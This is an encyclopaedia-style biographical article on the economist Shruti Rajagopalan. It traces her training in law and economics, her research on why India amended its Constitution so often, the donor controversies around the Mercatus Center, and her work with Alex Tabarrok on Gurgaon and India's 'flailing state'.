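# Shruti Rajagopalan: legal training, economics and work at the Mercatus Center

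## How did a law student from Delhi become an economist at the Mercatus Center?

Shruti Rajagopalan is an economist who studies India's laws, politics and public institutions. She is a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and hosts its podcast on India. The podcast's page, *Ideas of India*, lists her as a senior research fellow and includes an episode from 19 November 2026. Her work at the centre also includes its research programme on Indian political economy and Emergent Ventures India, which makes grants to people and projects connected with India. The Mercatus Center's 2024 staff profile, *Shruti Rajagopalan*, mentions both, as does the Federalist Society's *Shruti Rajagopalan*, a biography on the American lawyers' association's website that was still online in June 2026.

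Rajagopalan studied economics, then law, and then returned to economics, where she has stayed. Most of her academic work applies economic reasoning to public law, especially the Indian Constitution. That is an unusual choice, since people who connect economics with law tend to think of contracts and mergers.

### Delhi

The dates of her degrees are on the title page of her doctoral dissertation, Rajagopalan's *Economic Analysis of Amendments to the Indian Constitution* (2013). She took a BA at the University of Delhi in 2004 and an LLB there in 2007. A master's in law and economics followed in 2008, from a joint programme of the universities of Hamburg, Ghent and Bologna, and the doctorate from George Mason in 2013. (Later biographies call the European degree an LLM. It is the same one.)

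Economics began as a detour for Shruti Rajagopalan, who told Parv Tyagi in *The Economic Analysis of Law*, a 2021 interview for the Law School Policy Review, that she had always wanted to be a lawyer. When she left school, she could enter one of the new five-year law schools, or take an ordinary three-year degree and then an LLB. Most of the five-year schools were still little known, while Hansraj College, part of Delhi University, had a strong reputation in economics and had offered her a place. She thinks the newer law schools would probably have tempted her if they had been as established then as they are now.

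At Hansraj, Anil Kokrady taught her microeconomics, the study of how people and firms make choices and how those choices together determine prices. She told Tyagi that after his class she found it very hard to stop seeing the world that way, and she had thanked him in similar terms in her dissertation eight years earlier. Alka Kacker taught her public finance. The Delhi School of Economics was a short walk away, and she spent a lot of time in its canteen, drinking tea among master's students who constantly talked about economics.

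Rajagopalan encountered a different sort of economics as an intern at the Centre for Civil Society, a free-market think tank in Delhi. Parth Shah, who ran it, introduced her to classical liberal ideas and to Austrian economics, a tradition that treats prices as carriers of scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. He also lent her books by Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan that were hard to find in the city. Kokrady had given her a way to analyse choices in markets. She now saw economics applied to constitutions and the rule of law in Hayek's later books, and to politics in Buchanan's work with Gordon Tullock.

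Rajagopalan arrived at Delhi's Faculty of Law already thinking as an economist. She decided early on that law was an exciting subject but had no analytical framework of its own, while economics had one she found extremely powerful. On this view, legal training teaches students what a rule is and how to argue from it, without giving a general account of why the rule exists or how people will respond to it. Many legal theorists would object, and Tyagi opens the interview by mentioning other methods, including legal philosophy and feminist theory. Rajagopalan seems to have accepted that law can borrow from several frameworks and still preferred the economist's.

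She looked for people who combined the two subjects and found T.C.A. Anant, who was teaching a graduate course in law and economics at the Delhi School. She asked to sit in, and the course gave her a first formal introduction to the field, its main scholars and what to read. Anant and his colleague Jaivir Singh were then working on environmental law, while India's Supreme Court was addressing pollution in the public interest cases known as *M.C. Mehta v Union of India*. Drivers in Delhi were queuing for compressed natural gas, and Anant and Singh could explain the queues, which gave her a local example of the economic thinking she kept applying to her law cases.

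An internship with the constitutional lawyer Rajeev Dhavan during the same years gave her the close knowledge of the Constitution that Anant's course could not. She says she discovered many of the puzzles in her dissertation then. An older Mercatus Center profile in the same series, also titled *Shruti Rajagopalan*, also lists work at PILSARC, a public interest law firm in New Delhi, and a Koch Fellowship at the Center for Competitive Politics in 2006.

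### Economics applied to law and politics

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect the economy and also uses economic reasoning to explain legal rules. Rajagopalan associates the first approach with Ronald Coase, whose papers of 1959 and 1960 opened the modern field. Coase took the law as given and asked how it affected markets. An economist using this approach might ask how rent control, which caps what a landlord may charge, affects the supply of housing. Rajagopalan associates the second approach with Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar who used economics to ask why a legal rule exists or works as it does. She finds an early example of the second approach in Adam Smith, who wrote about English judges at a time when they earned a fee for each case. The fees led judges to compete for litigants, which helps explain the law they made.

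Either kind of work can stop at explanation or also make recommendations. An economist who shows that rent control shrinks the housing supply has explained an effect. To call the law bad, she also needs a goal, such as more housing.

Public choice is the economic analysis of politics, and it assumes that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as buyers and sellers do. If a legislature is considering a subsidy for sugar mills, a few mill owners stand to gain a great deal and lobby hard, while millions of taxpayers each lose a few rupees and don't lobby. The subsidy can pass even if it costs the public more than the mills gain. Economists call the owners' lobbying rent seeking, which means spending effort to gain income through political favour instead of producing something of value.

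Outsiders resist the assumption that people are the same in and out of the market, which Rajagopalan calls behavioural symmetry. Tyagi put the usual objection to her, that economic considerations have no place in some areas of life and so in some areas of law. She replied that nobody claims a family or a court is a market, only that the people in them weigh costs and benefits as they do everywhere else. She distinguishes this from saying that they are greedy. Judges may want to avoid reversal on appeal or to win promotion. Where they are elected, they want to keep their seats, and in India they may hope for a government post after retirement.

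The reply is good but incomplete. Those motives can conflict in the same judge, so the assumption predicts very little until someone establishes which incentives matter in a particular court.

Tyagi also asked whether the method implies free-market politics, given its association with the University of Chicago. Rajagopalan thinks the method can be separated from the politics. Any neoclassical economist starts from rational, self-interested individuals, and she points to research on prison overcrowding and the racial effects of criminal law that most readers would place on the left. She thinks ideology mainly affects which topics economists choose, and has more influence once they begin to make recommendations. She also disputes the Chicago label, because Coase wrote the 1959 paper while working in Virginia alongside Buchanan and Tullock, and she traces his approach to that group more than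 to Chicago.

### Virginia and New York

George Mason was a natural place to pursue this. Buchanan still lectured there, and she attended his lectures. Peter Boettke, who directed her dissertation, had built a graduate programme around what she calls Vienna-Virginia political economy, which combines the Austrian tradition with public choice. She began developing her ideas on the Indian Constitution in Boettke's seminar on constitutional political economy.

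That field is the economic study of how a society chooses and changes its basic political rules. For example, the owners of a new block of flats might have to decide, before any dispute arises, whether a bare majority or two thirds of them can change the building's rules. A bare majority makes decisions quicker but leaves each owner more exposed to whatever the others vote through, while a two-thirds rule gives the minority more protection but slows agreement. The owners don't yet know which side of a future dispute they will be on, a situation Buchanan and Tullock called the veil of uncertainty, so each has reason to look for the rule they expect to cause them the least harm and delay overall.

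Economists usually study this choice of rules separately from public choice, which covers what people do once the rules are in place. Rajagopalan's dissertation starts from a case where that separation fails. A constitution contains the rule for its own amendment, so politicians governing under it can change the rules while still obeying them. She argued that socialist planning was incompatible with India's Constitution and that Parliament kept amending the Constitution to make room for the plans.

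The other two members of her committee were Lawrence White and Richard Wagner. Wagner taught her first class in graduate school and became a co-author. In her second year White sent her a draft chapter on Indian planning from a book he was writing, and his research on the role of ideas in economics gave hers a new direction. Alex Tabarrok, another of her teachers at George Mason, also became a co-author.

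She spent the last two years of her doctorate as a visiting student at New York University with Mario Rizzo, who was not on her committee but worked through every draft of every chapter with her. Long before she took a job at the Mercatus Center, it had paid for her first three years of graduate study, along with summer fellowships, part of her dissertation research and her trips to archives in India. The Earhart and Bradley foundations funded her research in New York.

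### Purchase College and the return to Mercatus

Her first professorship was at Purchase College, part of the State University of New York. The biographies do not give the year she started, but one suggests it was 2013 or soon after. *Shruti Rajagopalan*, from the Classical Liberal Institute at New York University's law school, describes her as an assistant professor at Purchase who was "most recently" a visiting researcher at New York University. The older Mercatus profile and the author note to an article by Rajagopalan and Tabarrok in *The Independent Review* give the same rank.

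She became an associate professor sometime between 2013 and the summer of 2019. *Shruti Rajagopalan update* (August 2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Tabarrok writes with Tyler Cowen, gives her that rank and announces that she will join Mercatus the following week as a senior research fellow. It also mentions plans to teach at the Indian School of Public Policy, then newly formed, in New Delhi. *Emergent Ventures winners, fifth cohort* (2019), published on the blog a month later, lists her among the recipients of a Mercatus grant, for work on Indian political economy and economic policy, "in residence at Mercatus".

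She kept her professorship at Purchase for a time after joining Mercatus. A biography at the Centre for Civil Society, where she had once been an intern, lists her at both institutions, "currently on leave" from the college. Another version, the Centre's *Shruti Rajagopalan*, lists both posts but omits the leave. Tyagi's introduction in 2021 puts Purchase in the past tense, as do the Mercatus profile of 2024 and the Federalist Society's biography. Her leave thus began in 2019 or later, and she had probably left the college by 2021. She has kept a fellowship at the Classical Liberal Institute throughout.

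### The Mercatus Center and its donors

The Mercatus Center says on the university's website that it trains graduate students, conducts research on how markets improve people's lives and applies economics to public problems. Rajagopalan's part of this work is the India Political Economy Program, which aims to explain what in India's democratic politics, constitutional constraints and markets keeps the country from becoming freer and more prosperous.

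According to the Mercatus Center's *Independence of Research*, the centre is one of more than 90 at George Mason University and its faculty director reports to the provost, but it is a separate non-profit that takes no money from the university or the state of Virginia. Private donors fund it. The doc.surf encyclopaedia entry *Mercatus Center* puts its 2024 revenue at $39.3 million and its spending at $44.8 million.

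Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, an entry in a database of American grants, records 93 grantmakers. The largest by a wide margin is the George Mason University Foundation, with $210.9 million. This can be consistent with the centre's statement about university money, because the foundation is a separate charity that collects private gifts and passes them on. The American Association of University Professors' *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* describes money from the Charles Koch Foundation taking this route. Because the university's foundation and Mercatus are both private non-profits, Virginia's freedom of information law does not cover them, and outsiders can rarely learn who gave what or on which conditions.

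The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Charles Koch, the industrialist and libertarian philanthropist, has sat on the Mercatus board. The *Mercatus Center* page on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of such groups, reports that his foundation gave Mercatus $8.8 million between 2002 and 2012, and that two Koch-linked funds, DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, gave $5.5 million between 2010 and 2012.

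The dispute over donor influence peaked in April 2018, when the university released gift agreements it had long withheld. CBS News reported that deals paying the salaries of one or more professors at Mercatus gave the Koch foundation a say in hiring and firing professors. ThinkProgress, a left-wing outlet, described a five-member selection committee to which the foundation named two members. That gave the foundation influence but not control, yet the university's president, Ángel Cabrera, told staff that the deals did not meet the "standards of academic independence" he expected of any gift. His statement is better evidence than anything the critics wrote because he led the institution that had signed the deals.

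UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against Koch money in universities, reports in *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed* that the agreements dated from 2003 to 2011 and created professorships in the economics department. Rajagopalan's post is a research fellowship, which she took up in 2019.

Mercatus answers the general charge by citing its research independence policy, internal review, peer review and an open process for choosing projects. The university set up a committee, which reviewed hundreds of donor agreements and reported finding nothing "egregious". UnKoch My Campus replied in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee had confirmed its concerns about the Koch agreements and had ignored centres like Mercatus.

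## Why, in her account, has India amended its constitution so often?

India's Constitution took effect in January 1950. Parliament had amended it 97 times by 2013, when Rajagopalan finished her dissertation, and 105 times by 2021. The American Constitution, which is about 160 years older, has 27 amendments.

Rajagopalan attributes the frequent amendments to India's attempt to run two incompatible systems at once. The Constitution limited what the government could do to people and their property, but Soviet-style five-year economic plans required it to exceed many of those limits. She makes this case in three essays in her dissertation, and published the first as *Incompatible institutions* (2015) in the journal *Constitutional Political Economy*.

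### From plan to amendment

Rajagopalan told Tyagi that she found the pattern by going through the amendments one at a time, asking which court case had prompted each, which law the case was about, and why a legislature had passed that law. The answers often led back to the Planning Commission, which the government of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had set up in March 1950. A policy would appear in a plan, and Parliament or a state legislature would enact it. Someone would sue, and a court would strike the law down for violating the Fundamental Rights, the chapter of the Constitution that lists rights enforceable in court. The government could then have rewritten the law, but it repeatedly amended the Constitution instead.

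Her first full example is land reform in the state of Bihar. The first plan aimed to break up the large feudal estates of landlords called zamindars and give the land to peasants. The Constitution allowed the state to take property for a public purpose if the law provided compensation. Bihar's law paid on a sliding scale, with a poor owner getting twenty times the official assessment and a rich one three times. The Patna High Court struck down the law, holding that it denied the richer owners equal treatment. The new state could hardly afford to pay everyone properly, because it collected little tax and had the rest of the plan to fund.

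Bihar appealed to the Supreme Court, but Nehru's government did not wait for the ruling. In 1951 the provisional Parliament, made up largely of the people who had just written the Constitution, passed the First Amendment by 228 votes to 20. It created the Ninth Schedule, a list inside the Constitution of laws that no court could strike down for violating the Fundamental Rights, and put thirteen land laws on it. The amendment also let the state run an industry and exclude private firms from it, despite the constitutional freedom to carry on a trade. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment that same year.

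Bihar fits the later steps of the cycle better than the first. The Congress party had promised in its 1946 election manifesto to abolish the feudal system, and Bihar passed its law before the first plan appeared in 1951. Kerala follows the order more closely. Its land law dates from 1961, a decade into planning, and the Supreme Court struck it down the same year. In 1964 the Seventeenth Amendment widened the exceptions to the compensation rule and added 44 laws to the Ninth Schedule.

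Rajagopalan takes her explanation of why the two systems had to conflict from Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). A constitution binds officials to general rules that are announced in advance and are the same for everyone. Planners, however, need to change their methods as conditions change in order to meet their targets, and they must decide whose needs come first. Bihar's sliding scale illustrates this, since the state could make rich and poor owners more equal only by treating them differently. Other rights suffer too. For example, a government that allocates newsprint can hamper a newspaper without passing any law about speech. Hayek was writing about comprehensive planning, whereas Nehru's India kept a licensed private sector, so the conflict there was a matter of degree. She finds that it worsened as planning tightened after 1965.

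The dissertation lists thirteen of the first 44 amendments as directly serving the plans. In the interview with Tyagi, the number is "at least 14". The extra one may be the Twenty-Sixth, which ended the state's payments to former princes, since the dissertation discusses it with the others but doesn't list it. Two of the thirteen, the Third and the Seventh, did not follow a court defeat. They gave Parliament more power over matters that had belonged to the states, including the prices of essential goods.

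The thirteen or fourteen amendments that cut into rights are less than a third of the 44. Rajagopalan regards most of the others as administrative, dealing with matters such as state borders. Her thesis therefore explains the amendments that cut into rights much better than it explains the total number.

Her account corrects a common story, in which Nehru respected the Constitution and his daughter Indira Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1966, wrecked it. Nehru's government created the Ninth Schedule, and one of his last acts in office was to introduce the amendment that added those 44 laws. Gandhi amended more often and for more self-serving reasons, but the official justification barely changed. Rajagopalan goes too far, though, in telling Tyagi that any prime minister who pursued these policies would have got the same result. In 1975, after Gandhi had declared an Emergency and suspended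 elections and civil liberties, the Thirty-Ninth Amendment added 38 laws to the Ninth Schedule. It also tried to stop the courts from reviewing her own disputed election, which the five-year plans did not require.

### Why the framers left property exposed

The second essay is about why the framers made the Fundamental Rights so easy to amend. Most constitutions with more than one amendment rule give property the harder one, but India's framers gave it the easier one. Changes to the federal system or the powers of the Supreme Court need approval from half the state legislatures as well as Parliament, while changes to the Fundamental Rights need only Parliament's approval.

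Rajagopalan starts from Buchanan and Tullock's model, in which people weigh protection against delay, as the flat owners did. Suppose n of a group's N members must agree to any change. The harm C(n) that each member expects from changes others impose on him falls as n rises, and reaches zero when n = N, because everyone then has a veto. The effort of reaching agreement, D(n), rises with n. The best rule is the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n), so everybody would choose unanimity if agreement took no effort.

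She then changes what the members fear. A socialist framer may still worry that the state will take his property, but he also worries that private owners will block reforms he thinks society needs. This second cost, C₂(n), rises with n because each additional person who must agree can also refuse. He now minimises C(n) + C₂(n) + D(n), and his best rule can fall short of unanimity even when reaching agreement takes no time or effort. Two groups of equally rational people can thus choose different rules because they fear different things.

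She compares successive drafts as evidence. In 1928 a committee under Nehru's father Motilal, a liberal, proposed that amendments require a two-thirds vote of both houses, and a later convention raised this to four fifths. A 1945 draft by another liberal, Tej Bahadur Sapru, added approval by two thirds of the state legislatures. On 11 July 1947 a sub-committee chaired by B. R. Ambedkar, who later led the drafting of the Constitution, accepted a version that still required half the states to approve any amendment. Nehru missed that meeting and called another for the next day. The sub-committee then limited the state-approval requirement to a short list of subjects that did not include the Fundamental Rights.

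This is good evidence that Nehru wanted easy amendment, and the historian Granville Austin read the episode the same way. It is weaker evidence that he wanted it because of property. In the 1920s he had praised the Soviet constitution for its flexibility, and the change made freedom of speech and religion easier to amend, along with land rights. But the Assembly was arguing about compensation at the time, and its constitutional adviser, B. N. Rau, had warned that a strict property clause might obstruct "beneficial social legislation". K. T. Shah, a socialist who wanted no right to private property at all, proposed a far stiffer amendment rule, with a referendum. His proposal fits her theory rather well, since the constitution he wanted would have had no property clause to amend.

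### The rise and halt of the Ninth Schedule

In 2013, Rajagopalan counted 282 laws in the Ninth Schedule. Of these, 228 redistributed land, 24 regulated tenancies and rents, 20 controlled prices or quantities and 10 nationalised industries. Parliament added 64 laws in 1951–66 and 124 in 1966–78. In 1978–98 it added 97 and removed three. It added none after 1995.

Her third essay compares this record with a theory that Posner and the economist William Landes published in 1975. They argued that independent courts help interest groups. Suppose the sugar mill owners win their subsidy, and the next Parliament dislikes it but can't easily repeal it. Judges who answered to that Parliament would stop enforcing the law, while independent judges would keep applying it as the earlier Parliament intended. With independent judges, the subsidy lasts longer, so the owners will spend more to get it. The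 economists Mark Crain and Robert Tollison added that interest groups should need constitutional amendments less when independent courts protect their gains, and they found support for this in American states.

India had independent judges and a great many constitutional amendments. Rajagopalan argues that Landes and Posner assumed the original law was constitutional. When it isn't, independent judges strike it down, and the interest group that bargained for it must get the Constitution amended instead. The effect of independent courts therefore depends on how strong constitutional rights are and how hard the Constitution is to amend.

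| | Strong rights | Weak rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to amend** | Courts block transfers of wealth, and amendments rarely rescue them | Courts uphold transfers, as Landes and Posner expect |
| **Easy to amend** | Courts block transfers, and Parliament amends to rescue them (India, 1951–78) | Courts uphold transfers, so few need rescuing (India since 1978) |

To test this, she separates new laws from acts that revised a law already on the list. Revisions did not inherit protection, so Parliament had to list them too. She treats them as a sign that politicians were extending an existing benefit rather than trying to escape judicial review. Their share of additions rose, as she predicts, from 9 per cent in the first period to 52 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third. The measure is rough, because some revisions were plainly listed to escape judicial review. In 1972, for example,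 Parliament listed two revisions of Kerala's land law after the courts had struck down parts of them.

She describes the process as rent seeking at a constitutional level. The evidence consists mostly of the laws and the government's stated reasons for protecting them, and seldom shows anyone lobbying. Tamil Nadu is the clear exception. Its law reserved 69 per cent of government jobs and college places for disadvantaged groups, above the Supreme Court's limit of 50 per cent, and the state sent an all-party delegation to press members of Parliament to protect it. Parliament listed the law in 1994. Land reform looks different because its intended beneficiaries were a large part of the electorate.

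In her view, the halt came because using the Ninth Schedule had more drawbacks and fewer benefits than before. In *Kesavananda Bharati* in 1973, the Supreme Court ruled by seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the Constitution but could not destroy its basic structure, which includes democratic government and the separation of powers. In 1981 the Court applied this basic structure doctrine to every law added to the Ninth Schedule after the date of that judgment, 24 April 1973, and nine judges confirmed the rule in 2007. Only 66 of the 282 laws were added early enough to be exempt. The Forty-Fourth Amendment of 1978 had also removed the right to property from the Fundamental Rights, so most land laws no longer needed protection from it.

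The dates fit Rajagopalan's account only loosely, because both changes were in place by 1981 but Parliament listed another 97 laws between 1984 and 1995. Her account explains why the type of law being added changed better than it explains why the additions stopped when they did. Demand for additions continued, since the Congress manifesto of 2004 promised to put a law reserving private-sector jobs on the list. She told Tyagi in 2021 that the Journal of Legal Studies had accepted the paper after a long delay. The full version discussed here is the third chapter of the dissertation.

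### Easy rules and social revolution

A simpler explanation is that India amends its Constitution often because doing so is relatively easy. Rajagopalan told Tyagi that an economist would begin there. An American amendment, by comparison, normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. She objects that ease of amendment doesn't explain why anyone wanted the changes. It also doesn't explain why so many of the important amendments concerned land, banks and industry.

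The ease of amending India's constitution has depended partly on the ruling party's strength, which Rajagopalan's table misses because it treats the rule as easy throughout. On paper the rule is fairly demanding. An amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members voting in each house, and they must also be a majority of its full membership. Anuj Bhuwania, a professor of constitutional law, points out in Sarma's *India's Basic Structure Doctrine*, a 2023 interview, that Congress held more than two thirds of the seats from 1952 to 1967. It lost that majority in 1967 and won it back in 1971, and 19 amendments followed by 1977. Additions to the Ninth Schedule follow the same pattern, with none between 1964 and 1972. But party strength can't explain everything, because a coalition government added 55 laws to the schedule in 1990.

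The other challenge is that the framers intended the Constitution to permit social reform, so amending it for that purpose was not a failure. Fischer (2007), in *Which Road to Social Revolution?*, quotes Austin's description of the Constitution as "first and foremost a social document". Moiz Tundawala, Bhuwania's colleague, told Sarma that the framers saw it as a means to a social revolution and made it flexible for that reason. Rajeev Dhavan, with whom Rajagopalan had interned, argued in 1992 that socialism and constitutional government were compatible and that India had lacked only the political will. Rajagopalan answers that his remedy depends on incorruptible officials and on citizens who never abuse public power.

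Her broader answer is that the government abandoned the framers' ranking of individual rights above social goals whenever it became inconvenient. The framers put their social goals in a chapter called the Directive Principles, which courts could not enforce, and put individual rights in an enforceable chapter. She told Tyagi that they clearly meant rights to prevail in a conflict. They knew they had a choice, because Rau had recommended the opposite order. In 1971 the Twenty-Fifth Amendment reversed the ranking for laws that served some of the social goals.

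This argument is more persuasive about the Constitution's text than about the people who wrote and amended it. Her second essay shows that the framers deliberately left those rights easy to change, and many of them voted for the First Amendment within two years of adopting the Constitution. They don't seem to have thought they were betraying it. Planning did conflict with strong property rights, as she says, but calling the result "constitutional decline" also assumes that the rights should have prevailed.

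Land reform laws make up four fifths of the Ninth Schedule, and the conflict over them is hard to blame on socialism in particular. According to the dissertation, even C. Rajagopalachari, a liberal who later helped lead the opposition to planning, conceded that a strict compensation clause could delay the end of the zamindari system. India would probably have fought over land reform even without a Planning Commission.

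Rajagopalan also links the weakening of the Constitution to India's poor long-term growth. Fischer observes that after the market reforms of the 1990s, the economy grew and foreign investment arrived without any Fundamental Right to property. He adds that losing this right hurt the poor badly. Bangalore's technology parks stand on farmland that the state could take from peasants for little compensation, helped by a power that Parliament had claimed in order to redistribute land to them.

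### Courts, detention and parliamentary seats

Rajagopalan has since studied how the courts change the Constitution. As formal amendment became harder, she told Tyagi, judges relaxed the rules on who could bring a case in the public interest, so people who wanted a new rule found it easier to go to court than to lobby Parliament. She thinks the judges now rewrite the Constitution constantly and with no consistent principle. Senior judges currently choose new ones, and she would give that job to a committee that includes the government, the opposition, and serving and retired judges. With Shreyas Narla, she has also tracked petitions challenging detentions in Jammu and Kashmir, which the courts were slow to hear.

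Her most recent subject is delimitation, which decides how many parliamentary seats each state gets. For five decades the shares have been based on the 1971 census, so states whose populations have grown faster since then have fewer seats than their current populations would give them. In 2026 the government wanted to reallocate the seats and enlarge the lower house, but its 131st amendment bill failed in Parliament. (Bills are numbered separately from the amendments that pass, and their numbers run higher.) Rajagopalan discussed the failure on 24 April with Milan Vaishnav of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a webinar that the Mercatus Center released on its podcast in May. They argued that how money is divided between the states matters as much as how seats are divided.

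## What did she and Alex Tabarrok argue about Indian cities and the Indian state?

Rajagopalan wrote her best-known work on cities and government with Alex Tabarrok, the George Mason economist who taught her in graduate school. After studying what happened when India's government wanted to do things the Constitution forbade, she worked with Tabarrok on the problem of a government that has the legal power to act but lacks the people to carry out its decisions.

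### Gurgaon

Gurgaon, now officially called Gurugram, is a city in the state of Haryana, about half an hour's drive south of New Delhi. Until the late 1980s it was mostly poor farmland. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok, in *Lessons from Gurgaon, India’s private city* (2014), put its urban population at about 121,000 in 1991 and 1.5 million in 2011. (The second figure looks too high for the city alone, since the 2011 census counted about 1.5 million people in the whole district, villages included.)

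Haryana made it unusually easy to turn farms into building land. In much of India, a developer who wants to build on a farm can spend years getting permission from one office after another. Haryana let private companies buy land from farmers and apply for a licence to build on it, though in practice the state's chief minister decided who got one. Gurgaon was also close to Delhi's international airport, and India's market reforms of the 1990s brought in companies that wanted offices. These advantages make it hard to say how much of the growth came from private development itself.

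Nobody governed the new city as a whole. The offices and apartment blocks went up on village land around a small old town, and state agencies licensed them one at a time. Haryana did not create a municipal corporation, the usual government of a large Indian city, until 2008.

Private firms provided many of the services a city government normally would. TED's *Skyscrapers — but no sewage system. Meet a city run by private industry* (2016) describes a patchwork of companies that paved roads, collected garbage and provided security and firefighters. This worked well for services a developer could provide inside its own gates and charge residents for.

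Private provision worked badly for sewers in Gurgaon. A developer that owned a twentieth of the land and dumped its sewage outside the gates would save the whole cost of treatment and suffer perhaps a twentieth of the damage. The developers could have paid for a shared system, but each was better off if the others paid. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok reported a forecast that by 2021 the city would produce 533 million litres of sewage a day and have the capacity to treat 255 million. The Haryana government has since added treatment plants, and in 2017 it set up a metropolitan authority to run the main water and sewer lines. The state's intervention counts against treating Gurgaon as proof that a city can do without government.

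### One bribe or several

Haryana's licensing worked faster than other states', though it was hardly less corrupt. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok attribute this to the number of people a developer had to pay. An official who controls the only permit has a reason to keep his bribe moderate, because if he asks too much, the project dies and he gets nothing. When several officials each control a permit, each sets his bribe without regard for the business the others lose.

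As a made-up example, suppose the number of projects that go ahead is 100 minus the total bribe per project. A single official who charges b per project collects b(100 − b), which is highest at b = 50, so 50 projects proceed. With two officials, the first collects b₁(100 − b₁ − b₂), so his best bribe is half of 100 − b₂. The second does the same calculation, and they end up charging 33.3 each.

| Officials who can block a project | Bribe each charges | Total bribe per project | Projects that proceed | Total collected |
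|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

More officials mean fewer projects and less bribe money overall. The result is worse if the officials act in sequence and the second sees what the first charged. The first then asks for 50, the second for 25, and only 25 projects go ahead.

In the example, every finished project is a gain. But a chief minister who sells licences has little reason to consider how sewage will be disposed of, so the arrangement that got Gurgaon built quickly may also be partly why it was left without sewers.

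### Bigger private cities

Their remedy is to make private developments much larger. A company that owned a whole city would suffer all the damage from its own sewage, and it could recover the cost of a treatment plant through higher land prices. Their example of a city planned as a whole by a company is Jamshedpur, the steel town that Tata built and still largely runs. They want several such cities to compete for residents and businesses, so that none can treat people badly without losing them. Rajagopalan has also argued for these "competitive proprietary cities" in lectures, including one announced in Allegheny College's *Governance without Government*.

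The two parts of the plan conflict, because the larger each development is, the fewer competitors there can be within reach of the same jobs. Competition also protects newcomers better than it protects residents who have already bought a flat and put their children in a local school, and those residents cannot vote the owner out. India's state governments, whose licensing the plan is supposed to improve on, would probably also have to assemble the land.

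Tabarrok defends private cities on the grounds that public planning is no better. In Marginal Revolution's *Building the Voluntary City* (2014), he cites an estimate that India's urban growth will require the equivalent of a new Chicago every year for decades, and he thinks it unwise to count on far-sighted public planners when they have been so rare. This is a fair point about Indian cities as they are, but it is a better argument for trying one or two private cities than for relying on them.

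### Laws that outrun the state

Their next paper, "Premature Imitation and India's Flailing State" (2019), started from a sign Tabarrok saw in an expensive part of Mumbai. The sign asked people to avoid plastic bags, while less than a block away others were sleeping in the street. In a Marginal Revolution post with the same title, Tabarrok explains that he objects to India copying good policies before it has the state capacity to carry them out, not to copying good policies in general.

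According to the paper's figures, India had about a fifth as many government workers per person as the United States. It had 12 judges per million people, compared with 108 in the United States, and 135 police officers per 100,000 people, compared with a world median of 318. In 1902, the American federal government spent five times as much per person as India's did in 2006, though it tried to do far less.

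They trace the overreach to policymakers, who tend to speak English, come from upper castes and have studied abroad. In *Elite Imitation in Public Policy*, a 2020 episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen with both of them, Rajagopalan added that experts at international conferences talk about problems rich countries have not yet solved, such as plastic straws. They seldom talk about running enough buses, because their own cities already do, so an Indian official who follows the discussion comes home with the wrong priorities for India.

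Once a law exists, field officials have to deal with it. Amit Varma, the podcast's host, described a restaurant that had to have a single entrance under the liquor rules and several under the fire rules. The owner has to break one of the rules, and paying a bribe is cheaper than fighting. As more officials take bribes, each is less likely to be investigated. *Premature Imitation and India's Flailing State* (2020), a blog summary that shares the paper's title, quotes Rajagopalan and Tabarrok's term for this, "enforcement swamping". A squad that can investigate ten officials a month is a serious threat to twenty bribe-takers but hardly any threat to two thousand.

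The senior civil servants who write the rules gain the good opinion of their peers. This is a surprising explanation from two economists steeped in public choice, who could have said that officials write useless rules in order to sell exemptions. But these civil servants mostly don't collect the small bribes, and Rajagopalan suspects that a traffic policeman would prefer fewer rules.

### The head and the limbs

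The phrase "flailing state" comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who had worked in India for the World Bank. In *Is India a Flailing State?*, Pritchett (2009) tried to explain why a country with excellent national institutions had teachers who did not turn up and police who took bribes. He described the state as a capable head "no longer reliably connected via nerves and sinews to its own limbs". He did not consider India a failing state, because its elections were fair and its economy was booming.

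Pritchett mainly blames the faulty connection between policymakers and the officials who carry out their orders. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok put much of the blame on the policymakers, who issue more orders than any officials could carry out. They also draw on *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013), which uses "premature load bearing" to mean governments and donors expecting too much of young institutions, and "isomorphic mimicry" to mean copying the outward form of a working state to hide the lack of one. Rajagopalan and Tabarrok keep the first idea but doubt that the copying is meant to hide anything. In their account, Indian policymakers copy Western laws because they sincerely think the laws are good.

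### Testing the maternity law

The paper's four cases are maternity leave, housing, open defecation and the right to education. In 2017 India raised paid maternity leave from 12 weeks to 26 in workplaces with at least ten employees. By Rajagopalan and Tabarrok's count, only Canada and Norway offered more, and both were far richer. Tabarrok had already puzzled over the increase that spring in a Marginal Revolution post, *The Baffling Politics of Paid Maternity Leave in India* (2017).

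Rajagopalan and Tabarrok estimated that the law applied to 1.3 per cent of the labour force and under 1 per cent of all women, Scroll.in reports. About 70 per cent of Indian women did not work, and 84 per cent of those who did were in the unorganised sector or in firms with fewer than ten employees. Many jobs in larger firms were also informal, and the estimate assumed that women held a fifth of the remaining formal jobs. The pair called the law "phantom legislation", the legal scholar Antony Allott's term for laws that cannot have their promised effect. They thought even the employers it covered would probably ignore it, according to The Swaddle. In the podcast they added that employers who did obey might hire fewer women.

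Ghosh, Hao and colleagues (2025) provide a good test in *The Effects of Mandated Maternity Leave on Labor Market Outcomes in India*, which compares firms that had to lengthen their leave with firms that already offered more than the old minimum. Relative to the second group, women's employment in the first fell by 6 per cent within six months and by 10 per cent within four years. The entire loss was among women aged 18 to 35, and it came to about 250,000 jobs in the first months.

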